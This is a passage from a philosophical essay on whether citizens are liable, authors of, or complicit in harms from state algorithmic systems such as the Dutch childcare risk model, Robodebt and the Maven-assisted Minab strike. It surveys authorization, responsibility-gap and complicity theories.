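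Stilz could give a better answer using her idea of a common judge. The protection agency, which nobody hired, works for one side of a dispute. It does not hear the neighbour's account or apply the same rules to both men, so the referee analogy does not fit it. A state's courts can hear both sides. When Deanna Amato sued over her Robodebt, the Federal Court was as much her court as the government's, and it is plausible that Australians who rely on that system should bear the costs of its mistakes.

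This answer does not work for Minab, because the United States was not a common judge between Americans and Iranian schoolchildren. It used force for one side, based on that side's own view of the danger, as the agency did to the neighbour. Steinhoff makes the same point when he asks why an act that protects insiders and harms outsiders should count as authorized by the insiders. The authorization argument is therefore strongest when a state harms people who live under its own laws, and much weaker when it harms people abroad.

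### What lies outside the mandate

Stilz's guardian does not bind the ward when he gambles, and she accepts that citizens do not authorize acts that could not possibly count as an interpretation of their rights. How far citizens are liable depends largely on how generously one reads this limit. One objection is that nobody has a right to wage an unjust war, so no state can wage one by exercising its citizens' rights. Stilz replies that citizens have handed the judging over to the state. If an authorized state reasonably concludes that a dangerous regime threatens it, citizens are liable for the war even if that conclusion was gravely wrong. She holds American and British citizens liable for the Iraq war, and extends liability even to some abuses of power.

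Huseby thinks this stretches authorization too far. Suppose a woman gives an investor control of her savings. She keeps the gains and accepts the losses from ordinary trading, but hiring him does not make her liable if he secretly engages in insider trading. Otherwise it would be very risky to let anyone act for you. In Huseby's view, states likewise have no mandate for illegal or unjust acts, even though people are better off with a state than without one. People are better off still with a *decent* state, one that sincerely tries to follow international law and the principles of just war. So if preferring a state to none counts as authorizing it, the preference for a decent state should count as limiting what it may do.

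Huseby makes exceptions for acts done in "spotless good faith", for which citizens might still be liable, and for wrongs that citizens choose directly, as they would by voting for ethnic cleansing in a referendum. Voters rarely make such direct choices about data systems, but Dutch voters did in March 2018, when they rejected a law that let the intelligence services intercept internet traffic in bulk. The vote was 49 per cent to 47. The referendum was advisory, and the government brought the law into force after making small changes. The public does not seem to have authorized that law in any ordinary sense, yet under Stilz's argument citizens would still be liable for wrongs done under it.

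In *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars*, Begby (2012) sets an even narrower limit. He finds Stilz's argument cogent, but says it covers only acts that are unjustified yet excusable. In law, an example is someone who shoots an apparent attacker whose gun turns out to be a toy. He should not have fired, but he had good reason to think he should. Begby argues that the invasion of Iraq does not fit this description, and that probably no other case in recorded history does.

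Begby may well be right about wars, but office software is a more likely source of excusable mistakes. Suppose a tax office tests a risk model on past claims, publishes how it works, and gets approval from the data regulator. Then a large employer changes its payroll system, the records look odd, and the model wrongly flags several thousand of its workers. Nobody lied, the law allowed the model, and the error was hard to foresee. There may be no one to blame, so this may also be a responsibility gap. Authorization still gives the workers a claim on the public here, and this could be the argument's most useful application to AI.

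Jubb (2014), in *Participation in and responsibility for state injustices*, objects to the guardian analogy itself. A guardian holds a child's property because the child cannot authorize anyone to do so. Citizens cannot refuse the state either, so the analogy shows at most that someone can bind them without their authorization. Stilz could perhaps accept this and stop using the word "authorization", since the child's estate still has to pay. But she would then need another explanation of why it has to pay, such as that the guardian runs the estate for the child's benefit.

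Jubb's other complaint is about secrecy. In the 1980s Shirley Porter, the Conservative leader of Westminster City Council in London, had council homes in marginal wards sold to people likely to vote for her party. Poorer tenants ended up in unsafe housing or in other boroughs, and some got no housing at all. Porter ran the programme through a hidden structure that bypassed the elected council. The courts held her and her fellow conspirators personally liable for the council's losses of more than £40 million. Because Britain was a democratic legal state and councils have the power to sell houses, Jubb thinks Stilz would have to hold British citizens in general liable for a scheme designed to be hidden from them. Jubb does hold citizens responsible for the general shape of housing policy at the time, which gave Porter the opportunity.

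But secrecy does not always release citizens from responsibility. People in any country with an army accept that the army will keep its target lists secret, so they cannot disown a strike just because they did not see the list. Porter's secrecy was different because she used it to get around the rules through which the public controlled her. A government that hides its own lawyers' warnings does the same.

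### Which side the cases fall on

The Dutch scandal falls partly within the officials' mandate and partly outside it. It is hard to say that officials exceeded it by reclaiming whole allowances while the country's top judges were upholding the practice, even though the judges later changed their minds. This part looks like a referee's wrong call, a mistake made within the official's authority, and by Stilz's argument Dutch citizens are liable for it.

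The use of nationality in the risk model is different because it was unlawful. Treating people as more suspect for being foreign is also hardly a plausible interpretation of everyone's *equal* right to freedom. The government cannot claim an honest mistake for the period after its own lawyer's warning in March 2017.

Taken literally, this would split individual families' claims. A mother whom the model flagged partly because of her nationality, and who then lost a year's allowance under the strict rule, could claim against the public for the rule but only against the officials for the flag. No compensation office could work this way, and it would be unfair to ask a victim to prove which part of the harm was lawful.

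Robodebt is the case most like the guardian who gambles. The scheme was unlawful, and officials had been advised of this before it began. On Huseby's reading, Australians did not authorize it. Stilz could answer that checking whether people receive the right amount is a normal job for a welfare office, and that citizens are liable even when the state does such a job badly or abuses its power. It is also unclear whose good faith counts. Cabinet had misleading advice, so some ministers may have approved the scheme honestly while people in the departments knew the advice was misleading. A theory that treats the state as a single judge does not settle cases where one part of the state has deceived another.

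Part of the money is owed whether or not voters authorized what the state did, because a state must return payments it had no right to take, just as a shop must refund a customer it has overcharged. Authorization matters for the harm that a refund does not undo, such as months of fear, or the deaths of the two young men whose mothers spoke to the royal commission.

The voters' mandate may not cover the Minab strike or the war it was part of. The UN mission considered the war contrary to the UN Charter, which would put it outside the mandate as Huseby defines it, though Stilz did not absolve Americans of responsibility for the Iraq war on similar grounds. Whether the mandate covers the strike depends on facts that are still in dispute. If officers merely trusted old records and Maven too much, their error was careless but perhaps honest. If they acted recklessly, as the UN mission found, their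 error was neither excusable nor a reasonable judgment about anyone's rights.

Under a strict mandate limit, citizens in all three countries owe less the worse their government behaves. Families harmed by an honest official can seek compensation from the public, while families harmed by a dishonest one have to sue the official, who usually cannot pay. Huseby calls this a responsibility shortfall and argues that discrimination at home creates a similar problem. If the favoured citizens authorized a racist law, then a racist state counts as legitimate, and if they did not, its victims have no claim on them.

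Institutions can be legally liable for wrongs they did not authorize. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if she had forbidden them. Under the rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001, what an official does in an official capacity counts as an act of the state even when it exceeds the official's authority. These rules make the state liable, but they do not settle whether it is fair for the money to come from citizens. Both kinds of liability also rest on reasons other than authorization. An employer, for example, pays because she set up the business, profits from it and can supervise the staff. If Dutch or Australian citizens should pay for deliberate wrongs as well as honest mistakes, the reason is more likely to be of this kind. Huseby reaches a similar view, and would make citizens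 liable for unauthorized wrongs if they can pay and if the prospect of paying encourages them to control their state.

### Whether a later vote can ratify a harm

Voters might also authorize an act after it has happened. If an agent signs a contract without permission, the principal can legally ratify it, and the contract then binds her as if she had approved it from the start. To ratify it, she must know the important facts and accept the whole contract.

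Dutch voters had an unusually good chance to judge their government over the childcare scandal in the March 2021 election, because a parliamentary committee's findings were already public. The cabinet had resigned over the scandal two months earlier. Mark Rutte's party won just under 22 per cent of the vote and 34 of the 150 seats. The four governing parties together gained two seats, and in January 2022 they formed a government again with Rutte as prime minister. The Socialist Party, whose member Renske Leijten had helped to expose the scandal, fell from 14 seats to nine.

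The election result is poor evidence of ratification, though it could be read as forgiveness or indifference. The coronavirus pandemic dominated the campaign, and voters could not use their ballots to accept a party's record on the virus while rejecting its record on benefits. Pieter Omtzigt, the other member of parliament who had pressed the case, received more than 340,000 personal votes. But he stood for the Christian Democrats, one of the parties in the cabinet that had resigned, so a vote for him also supported a party that had presided over the harm he uncovered. People who wanted to punish everyone involved had little choice, because most parties had called for a harder line on fraud.

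More fundamentally, the government was no longer defending what it had done. It had accepted that the parents had suffered an injustice and had promised each of them at least 30,000 euros. Voters could not adopt a decision the government had already disowned, just as a principal cannot adopt a contract her agent has already cancelled. At most, they returned to power people who had done wrong and said they would put it right. Some voters may have cared very little about the parents, and Stilz's 2023 argument gives a reason to blame those voters, but the election result does not show how many there were. Whatever voters meant, they could not cancel the parents' claims, least of all those of parents who had no vote.

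The American election of 2004 is a stronger example. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) treats George W. Bush's re-election as a vote to continue the Iraq war, and holds the American people culpable for it as a political collective. Bush had promised to carry on with the war, and it was public knowledge by then that the invaders had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Voters who re-elected him were choosing what would happen next, which is much closer to ordinary authorization than judging something already over. But about 48 per cent of voters chose John Kerry, so treating the choice as theirs too requires a further argument, such as Hobbes's point about accepting the majority's decision.

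Australians re-elected the government in May 2019, when Robodebt was still sending out debt notices and its false debts had been in the news for more than two years. Anyone who followed the subject knew that the scheme's income averages were often wrong. But the legal advice that the scheme was unlawful was still secret, and voters who did not know the government was breaking the law did not approve the lawbreaking by re-electing it. They may have approved, or at least tolerated, the rough treatment of welfare recipients that newspapers were describing.

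The president was not on the ballot in the American midterm elections of November 2026, but voters could still judge the war and the policy of using AI to choose targets faster. Without the Pentagon's report, however, they could not approve or reject the way their officers had picked the school.

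## Whether a machine's decision can be made in the public's name

Hobbes's landowner owes the price of the horse because his steward bought it on his authority. Suppose the steward lets a machine pick the horse and pays for it unseen. The landowner authorized the steward, but nobody acting for him chose this horse. Many public decisions now have a similar structure. Governments use algorithmic systems for work ranging from welfare benefits to asylum applications, as Smuha (2026) describes in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*. If only a person can make a decision in the public's name, the chain of authorization from voters breaks at its last step, when an official acts on a score produced by software.

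### What an official has to be able to do

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel believe that a machine's decision cannot be made in the public's name. Their book *Reclaiming the Public* distinguishes acting for people from acting in their name. Parents who pick a school for their daughter act for her. A public institution acts in its citizens' name when its decisions fit their outlook closely enough that they can regard the decisions as their own. The decisions are then attributable to the citizens, and others may hold them responsible. Elections matter only insofar as they produce this fit. Dorfman and Harel doubt that a decision supported by a slim majority is also the decision of those who were outvoted, whereas Hobbes thought that the outvoted had agreed to it in advance.

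The responsibility they have in mind is fairly mild. Volokh (2026), reviewing the book in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, quotes them as saying that attributing a decision to a citizen does not make it right to blame or prosecute her for it, but that she ought to take some responsibility for it and "cannot remain indifferent to it."

Dorfman and Harel think an official can act in the public's name only if two conditions are met. The official must belong to a community of practice, a body of colleagues who work out together what the public interest requires and defer to the shared answer over their private views. Politicians must also be able to step in, change the practice and revise its norms. Good intentions are not enough without these conditions, because the law leaves gaps, such as how much benefit of the doubt to give a mother who has lost three receipts from two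 years ago, and the official has no ready-made public opinion to look up. Perfect obedience is not enough either. In *The Case Against Privatization*, they argue that a mercenary who does exactly what the state orders conforms to the order but does not execute it, so the killing is his own act and not the state's.

Software looks a good deal like the mercenary. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, make the case against it in roughly four steps:

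1. The value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on how good they are.
2. Public decisions are of this kind, and their legitimacy depends on someone making them in the name of all.
3. A decision counts as made in everyone's name only if people can debate it openly, which requires that they can see how it came about, take part in it and challenge it.
4. AI algorithms often fail these requirements, and the cause is structural, so it will not go away as the technology matures.

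They conclude that an AI algorithm's decisions are not public decisions, and that a state which uses AI extensively weakens its citizens' authorship of what it does.

The fourth step seems too weak for that conclusion, because if algorithms *often* fail the requirements, some may pass. A program that calculates child benefit from a published table, with a clerk who hears complaints, seems to meet all three. The argument is much stronger against the Dutch risk model, which gave officials a score they could not understand or explain to a parent.

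On this argument, citizens also have nothing to take responsibility for when the scores harm people, because the scores were never the public's acts. A government could then free its voters from responsibility for any task by automating it. Dorfman and Harel would not welcome this. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), they object to handing tasks to private firms partly because it erodes citizens' sense of shared responsibility. They want the public to keep both the decisions and the responsibility. But their theory does little to explain what the public owes once the government has given the decisions away.

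Volokh doubts that human officials ever met the standard. If a friend questions him at length about his tastes and then buys him a present, the present is for him, but he did not choose it. It is even less plausible that a state replicates the outlook of the millions of people it acts for, since they disagree with one another. Volokh also points to institutions such as independent agencies and juries, which usually give no reasons for their verdicts. Politicians may not steer these institutions, yet few people would call them illegitimate.

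Volokh still thinks we should be responsible for what our agents do, because this gives us an incentive to choose and supervise them well and compensates victims. On that view it makes little difference whether the agent is a person or a program. A taxi firm has the same reason to take care with driverless cars as with drivers, and an injured pedestrian needs compensation either way. This is a simpler basis for public liability than authorship, but like the international rules on state responsibility, it does not extend responsibility from the state to its citizens.

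### Reasons the public can follow

In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari (2024) raise a similar worry about AI from a different theory of democracy. They start from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's claim that citizens need to be able to *see* that the state treats them as equals. Citizens cannot just trust that it does, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and favour their own side. They derive two requirements for agencies and courts from this claim. A decision must rest on reasons that connect it to the law and to the facts of the particular case, and those reasons must be accessible to the person affected and to others with a stake in the decision.

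Machine learning has trouble with the first requirement because it sorts cases by their resemblance to earlier ones. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she owns a sports car and sports-car owners tend to speed, even if she was speeding. Beckman and colleagues say that a court that relies on a reoffending score risks doing something similar, because the score reflects how closely a defendant resembles people who reoffended and got caught. Human officials profile people too, but usually by a few visible traits, whereas a model can use any feature in the data.

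On the second requirement, Beckman and colleagues argue that several kinds of opacity make one another worse. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that people cannot read as rules. Researchers often cannot say why one design works better than another. Journalists and politicians tend to understand the technology poorly. Its failures can come from details no human would notice, and suppliers may keep the system secret. Beckman and colleagues compare this to a trial with secret laws, secret evidence and an anonymous judge.

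Parts of this have aged since the article first appeared online in 2022. Researchers can now interpret some of what happens inside a neural network, and language models can write out reasons that cite the statute and the claimant's own papers. Neither development quite answers the objection. A fully readable risk model would still flag a family for resembling other families. A language model's written reasons look much more like an official's, but they do not always match what actually produced the result. (Officials also rationalize, of course.)

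In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legal basis of SyRI, a system that combined several government databases to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court found the intrusion into people's private lives unjustified, mainly because outsiders could not tell how the system reached its results.

Other writers think better explanations would not be enough. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk criticizes the popular idea of telling a person what would have changed her result, for example that the office would have approved her claim if she had worked four more hours a week. This may help her with the next application, but it leaves her dependent on experts and does not help the public scrutinize how the state uses its power. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), even a fully transparent AI system cannot take part in the public argument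 on which democratic legitimacy depends.

Frost (2024) argues in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* that officials keep track of what a divided public wants by arguing with one another and with elected politicians, and that much of what they know is practical know-how no one has written down. A model trained on past files takes no part in those arguments and lacks that know-how, so Frost expects the loss to remain even if engineers overcome bias and opacity. Robodebt gives this some support, although its software involved no machine learning. Staff who used to phone employers knew that students and casual workers have uneven incomes, and the department removed that step.

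Frost calls the result "impoverished" publicness, which suggests that a decision can be more or less public. This seems more plausible than the view that a decision stops being public as soon as software makes it, and it also fits offices where software does only part of the work.

### When officials make the output their own

One natural reply is that an official who adopts a system's output makes it her own, as a minister does when she signs a letter drafted by an adviser. The law often works this way. Australian social security law allows the head of the department to use computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the head's own. NED's *The Digital Battlefield for Democratic Principles* (2023) reports that a Polish court described an algorithm that assigned judges to cases as an "expression" of an official procedure, and therefore considered it public information.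 Citizens would have had a weaker claim to see the algorithm if it had been a mere tool that belonged to nobody in particular.

When a state does not accept a computer's output as its own decision, a citizen who relied on it can bear the loss, as happened in *Pintarich*, a 2018 case in Australia's Federal Court. The tax office had sent a man a computer-generated template letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the office then said it had never waived the interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the office, holding that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and that no official had done so. The third judge objected that the law should not lag behind the way governments now work. The majority's reasoning comes close to Dorfman and Harel's conclusion.

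A parliament can pass a law that attributes any decision to anyone. If it declared that the roll of a die counts as the minister's decision, the result would legally bind the minister, who would still not have thought about the case. An official adopts a machine's output in a fuller sense only if the official could have refused it and had some basis for doing so. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had consulted a commercial risk score with a secret formula. The court said that such a score must not determine the sentence and that the judge must give independent reasons. This is a sensible test, but a judge influenced by a high score can still find other reasons to justify a long sentence.

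Officials differ widely in how much they apply their own judgment to a machine's output. Beckman and colleagues mention a profiling tool at the Swedish employment service whose users seem to override it much more than its designers intended. Heavy workloads discourage overriding, particularly where a government bought the system to save money. A Progressive Post review of Smuha's book on the subject lists the loss of nearly all front-line officials' discretion among the dangers of such systems. In the Dutch tax office, an official checked each high-scoring file by hand. That official therefore adopted the decision to reclaim a family's money, but hardly adopted the score that had selected the family for checking.

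The Minab strike is a harder case. Commanders chose whether to fire, so formally a person made every decision. Dorfman and Harel hold that only a state can wage war and that every act in it must be attributable to the sovereign. If the planners had minutes to approve a list that earlier teams had taken hours to compile, it is doubtful that they judged each target, and a signature under those conditions is closer to the minister's die than to the signed letter. But they may have judged each one, since the public does not know how long anyone spent on the school.

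### The decision to deploy

Perhaps only the decision to use a system needs to be the public's act, not each of the system's outputs. Beckman and colleagues reach a similar view. They allow opaque systems in public administration if the decision to introduce them rests on reasons that citizens can see and assess, and if the bodies that hear appeals do not use such systems themselves. The choice of method would then be the public's, much as the public can choose to pick jurors by lottery without choosing any particular juror.

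The Dutch tax office did not meet this standard, because it began scoring claims without a new law or public debate. The Australian government announced Robodebt and gave a reason for it, but hid the legal advice against it. The requirement about appeals is weaker than it looks, because human judges at the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years, and the Australian department ignored a human tribunal that ruled against it. Beckman and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary and sufficient for legitimacy, but a government also has to obey its appeal bodies.

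A decision to "use software to find overpaid benefits" leaves open which data to use, how many wrong accusations to accept for each right one, and what counts as suspicious. The people who build the system settle many of these questions. The Progressive Post describes this as value choices moving into the hands of an obscure class of software developers. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that if a company that answers to no voter sets the goals of a system that steers an agency, the country has at best a kind of benign technocracy, even if the company's software makes better decisions than officials would.

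That argument applies less to systems that agencies build themselves. Volokh also argues, about private prisons, that if contractors escape the rules that bind public bodies, the state can write those rules into the contract or into law. It could similarly require a software supplier to publish its thresholds, submit them to a parliamentary committee and change them on request. A system run on those terms would be open to political intervention, which is half of what Dorfman and Harel require of officials. It is more doubtful that the system could ever meet the other half, which is belonging to a community of practice.

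Defenders of public AI also point out that human bureaucracies are opaque. A policeman who recognizes a suspect, for example, often cannot say how. Beckman and colleagues accept this, and conclude that a camera may replace a step that nobody used to explain, such as matching a face to a driving licence. They object when software replaces a step for which officials did give reasons. This test is useful because it compares the system with what the office did before. In the Dutch case, that included officials looking at nationality when they investigated organized fraud.

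### If nobody is to blame

The same problem appears in the debate about responsibility gaps. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if a weapon that chooses its own targets committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly, the commander did not control its choice of target, and no one can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because somebody must be accountable for deaths in war.

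In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility in such cases. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not at fault, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, some assurance that he took care, and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and it applies to anyone who caused or helped to cause a harm and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, whether or not they did anything wrong.

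Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Carol's program speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. In a brief gap in the fog, the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the program nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and both people are answerable. In a realistic case, the testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants would be answerable too. Answerability does not shrink as more people share it, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to respond. But the victims cannot question everybody, and singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener proposes that someone suitably placed volunteer, which gives the others permission to hold that person answerable.

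Critics can reply that this changes the subject, since Sparrow was asking about blame. Kiener answers that once people reliably explain themselves to those they have harmed, it is unclear what blame would add, except where the explanations uncover a fault. That may be right about a pure accident. But Kiener separates answerability from legal liability to compensate, so a Dutch family could receive many sincere explanations and still be in debt.

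Kiener's account fits ministers and senior officials, since they helped to bring the system about and their jobs oblige them to guard against wrongful debts. It is a poor fit for ordinary voters, because Kiener counts people as causes only if their contribution was sufficient for the harm or a necessary part of what produced it. In an election that a party wins by 100,000 votes, a single vote for the winner is neither. Kiener notes that someone who drops the causal condition could extend answerability to people outside the causal chain who had an obligation to guard against the harm. Whether voters are answerable would then depend on whether they have such an obligation towards systems they may never have heard of.

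The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) moves responsibility up from the operator more directly. He denies that autonomous weapons create a *moral* gap in responsibility, though he allows that there may be a legal one. He argues that if politicians and commanders deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable and could kill many people, they are responsible for the unjust deaths that follow. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. On this view, the weapon's unpredictability is part of the reason to blame the people who approved it, rather than an excuse for everyone involved.

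Miller also holds that a machine cannot follow a moral principle as such. It can only track a physical stand-in, such as by firing at two-legged figures that carry weapons and wear a certain colour, with nobody else close by. A few programmers and commanders choose the stand-in, so what looks like the machine's judgment rests on theirs. This also applies to risk models, where staff decided which old claims to mark as incorrect.

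Miller's argument does not cover software that was seriously tested before deployment and then made an error no reasonable person would have expected. The state might then be to blame even if no official is, provided that the software acted as one of its members and, as Storrs-Fox requires, people played an appropriate part in the action. Without such people, the whole organization may be no more culpable than a dog that soils the carpet. Storrs-Fox therefore wants regulators to require, as far as possible, that AI agents act only as members of groups with people in the right roles.

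So leaders are to blame when they were careless, but when they were careful and had automated too much of the work, there may be no one to blame. In both cases, citizens can become liable for repairing the harm, but they don't share the blame.

### How much of the harm the public owns

The three positions lead to different answers about money. Suppose a benefits office flags 10,000 claims a year with a model it has tested in public. Tests show that about 2 per cent of flags will be wrong, so the office expects to accuse 200 innocent families a year. Then the supplier updates the model without telling the office, and the new version wrongly flags 900 families before anyone notices.

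If officials adopt the system's outputs as their own, all 900 accusations are acts of the state, and by Stilz's argument, citizens of a democratic legal state are liable for each of them as long as the office stayed within its mandate. The families do not have to show how the error arose, which helps them greatly because they can see only a letter demanding money.

If the public is responsible only for the choice to deploy, it is clearly liable to the 200 families whom the office knew it would accuse by mistake. The other 700 have to show that the office should have expected errors like theirs. This is often easy with machine learning, because unannounced updates and shifting data are well-known hazards. On Miller's reasoning, a government that knowingly adopts an unpredictable system is also responsible for its unexpected errors. The two positions therefore reach similar conclusions about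 systems that everyone knows to be unpredictable. They differ most when a simple, well-tested program fails in a new way.

They also differ over systems that officials introduced in secret. If the public owns only the choice to deploy a system, it does not own a choice that officials hid from it to escape its control. The Dutch parents whom the risk model picked out would then have a claim on the responsible officials, and perhaps on the state as a legal body, but not on citizens as authorizers.

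On Dorfman and Harel's strict view, none of the 900 accusations can be attributed to citizens, and the deployment may not be attributable to them either if it removed the decisions from their control. To hold citizens responsible, the families would then have to rely on some other connection between citizens and the harm, such as the taxes that paid for the model or the savings it produced. This is odd, because on the same view the state wronged the families by letting a machine decide at all. A more natural reading is that a state that improperly hands over a decision remains liable for what follows, like a surgeon who lets an unqualified friend operate.

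## Whether paying taxes, voting and using AI make people complicit

A Dutch taxpayer who never authorized the childcare risk model still helped pay for it. Even if the tax office did not act in her name, she may be complicit in what it did. Philosophers use "complicity" to mean responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else mainly commits.

Someone who lends a burglar a ladder, knowing what he wants it for, both contributes to the burglary and takes part in it. A taxpayer knowingly takes part, with millions of others, in keeping the government running, but her own contribution makes almost no difference to any government system.

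### What one taxpayer contributes

*On complicity and compromise* (2017), by Chiara Lepora of the aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin, summarizes their 2013 book of the same name. Lepora and Goodin hold that someone is complicit in another person's wrong if she makes a secondary contribution to it that is at least potentially causal. Members of a gang who carry out a robbery together are more than complicit, because each of them is a full perpetrator. Someone who forgives a robbery long after it happened is not complicit, because forgiving it did nothing to bring it about.

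Complicity comes in degrees on this view. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, a contribution counts for more if the wrong could hardly have happened without it, or if it comes late in the chain of events. It also matters whether the contributor could undo it and whether she helped to plan the wrong. Lepora and Goodin combine the contribution with three other factors to work out how much blame a complicit person deserves:

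blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how wrong the main act was. Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew the act was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal, but her responsibility is zero, so her blame is too. Shared purpose is how much the person wanted what the wrongdoers wanted.

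The Maven contract illustrates how small a taxpayer's contribution is. In 2024 the Pentagon agreed to pay Palantir up to 480 million dollars for the system over five years, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it raised the limit by 795 million the following year, to 1.275 billion dollars through 2029. The IRS, the US tax agency, processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns in fiscal 2025. Divided equally among them, the contract comes to 7.83 dollars per return, or 1.57 dollars a year. But according to the IRS's *Returns filed, taxes collected and refunds issued*, individual income tax supplied only 2.9 trillion dollars before refunds, out of total collections of about 5.3 trillion. That reduces the average share to about 86 cents a year, or less if the Pentagon does not spend up to the limit.

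The figure may rise. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked for more than 1.5 billion dollars for Maven in fiscal 2027 alone. By the same calculation, that would be about five dollars per tax return.

To estimate a taxpayer's blame, we can score each factor in the formula from 0 to 1 and give the strike on the school in Minab a badness of 1. One taxpayer supplied roughly a 163-millionth of Maven's funding, so even if she were fully responsible for paying, the first half of the formula would come to about 0.000000006. She is much less than fully responsible, since she has to pay tax and may never have heard of Maven.

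The second half does not include the size of the contribution. If the same taxpayer shared the wrongdoers' purpose to a degree of only 0.1, she would score 0.1, about sixteen million times as much. These illustrative numbers suggest that a taxpayer's blame depends almost entirely on her attitude, even on an account that starts from causes. Few taxpayers will have that attitude, because people can want a strong army without wanting it to bomb a school.

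The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, whose *Not in Their Name* (2019) examines whether citizens are culpable for state action, thinks even this tiny share overstates the taxpayer's part. One person's taxes are unlikely to affect which projects the government funds. If the taxpayer had withheld her 86 cents, Palantir would presumably have received the same payment. Lawford-Smith thinks citizens are complicit only if they make a difference to what the state does, and she says the same about party supporters. Her example is Arapeta, a New Zealander who votes for the Green Party, praises it in public and canvasses for it. He is not complicit in what the party does in office, because he alone does not induce it to do anything.

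The political theorist Lucia Rafanelli objects that a contribution can matter without being decisive. Many small contributions together let the state act, and Rafanelli sees no reason why the people who made them can't be complicit. Lepora and Goodin also seem to allow for more complicity than Lawford-Smith does. They count a contribution as "potentially essential" if the wrong would have depended on it in some possible course of events, as with a back-up assassin who never has to fire. An election can come down to one vote, so a vote for a party might count in this way, though a voter knows less than the assassin about what they are contributing to.

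Like Lawford-Smith, the legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and causality* that people are complicit in a wrong only if they made a difference to it.

Citizens can also encourage a harm by tolerating it. Lepora and Goodin count condoning a wrong or looking away from it as complicity only when it leads the wrongdoer to carry on. Some Australians may have been complicit in Robodebt more in this way than through the taxes they paid for it, since a government has less reason to stop a scheme whose faults are already in the news if it sees no outcry at the polls. But it is hard to show that any one person's indifference had this effect.

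### Doing one's part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz developed a rival account in *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many airmen took part that none could have changed the number of dead by staying behind. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that an airman who therefore said he did not care what happened would be morally defective. Each airman owes the dead something that a person at home in Iowa does not, such as regret, memory and self-scrutiny.

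Kutz finds the reason in the airman's participatory intention, meaning that the airman intended to do his part in something a group did together. When friends plan a picnic, one buys the wine and another buys the cheese. Neither purchase causes the picnic by itself, but the picnic explains why each friend went shopping. Kutz therefore holds that someone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*).

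This goes against two principles that many people find natural, that we answer only for harms we made a difference to and only for events we control. Kutz keeps these principles for things a person does alone. He calls a person the "exclusive author" of an act if she can say "I did it," and an "inclusive author" of what her group does if she is one of those who can say "We did it."

Kutz expects people to deny that they were taking part. In one of his examples, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit because he goes on working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. In another example, Miriam, a pacifist, develops technology in a university laboratory funded by the Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense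 only as part of the larger project, which is likely to produce weapons, so she must have accepted her part in it.

Many AI researchers are in a position like Miriam's. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) report in *The implicated scientist* that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI spending rose from 269 million dollars in 2022 to 4.3 billion in 2023. They also describe an analysis of the department's research grants that found even calls for "basic" research favoured proposals that fitted military aims, such as training students for defence work. If so, a researcher with one of these grants can hardly say that military use never came up.

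Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia don't blame such researchers, though. They adopt Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject," which he uses in the *Introduction for The Implicated Subject* for people who don't directly cause a harm but help to sustain it or benefit from it. Implication requires less than Kutz's complicity, because an implicated person need not intend to do her part in anything.

Pauer-Studer accepts much of Kutz's view but thinks his answer to Miriam relies too heavily on psychology. Some people are so good at deceiving themselves that they could describe their work in Miriam's way without discomfort. Pauer-Studer instead asks whether the description is coherent, given the institution's rules and aims. A basketball player can break a rule, but he cannot reject the game's basic rules and still be a basketball player. Similarly, some jobs exist only because of the institution's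 purpose. Her main case is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, who could not coherently separate his role from the principles of the organization that gave it to him.

This seems a better test for people who work on AI systems, since it does not require guessing what an engineer was thinking. An engineer who builds a tool for ranking targets cannot coherently say that her work has nothing to do with choosing them, though the claim would be much more plausible from someone who maintains the same firm's payroll system.

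Whether ordinary citizens are complicit depends a lot on how much intention Kutz's principle requires. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) argues for expanding the principle so that knowing participation is enough for blame, even if it has no causal effect. But a taxpayer who knows that some of her money funds the army does not obviously participate in a particular strike, and her knowledge alone does not settle the question on either Kutz's or Lawson's account.

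### Pasternak on citizens as authors

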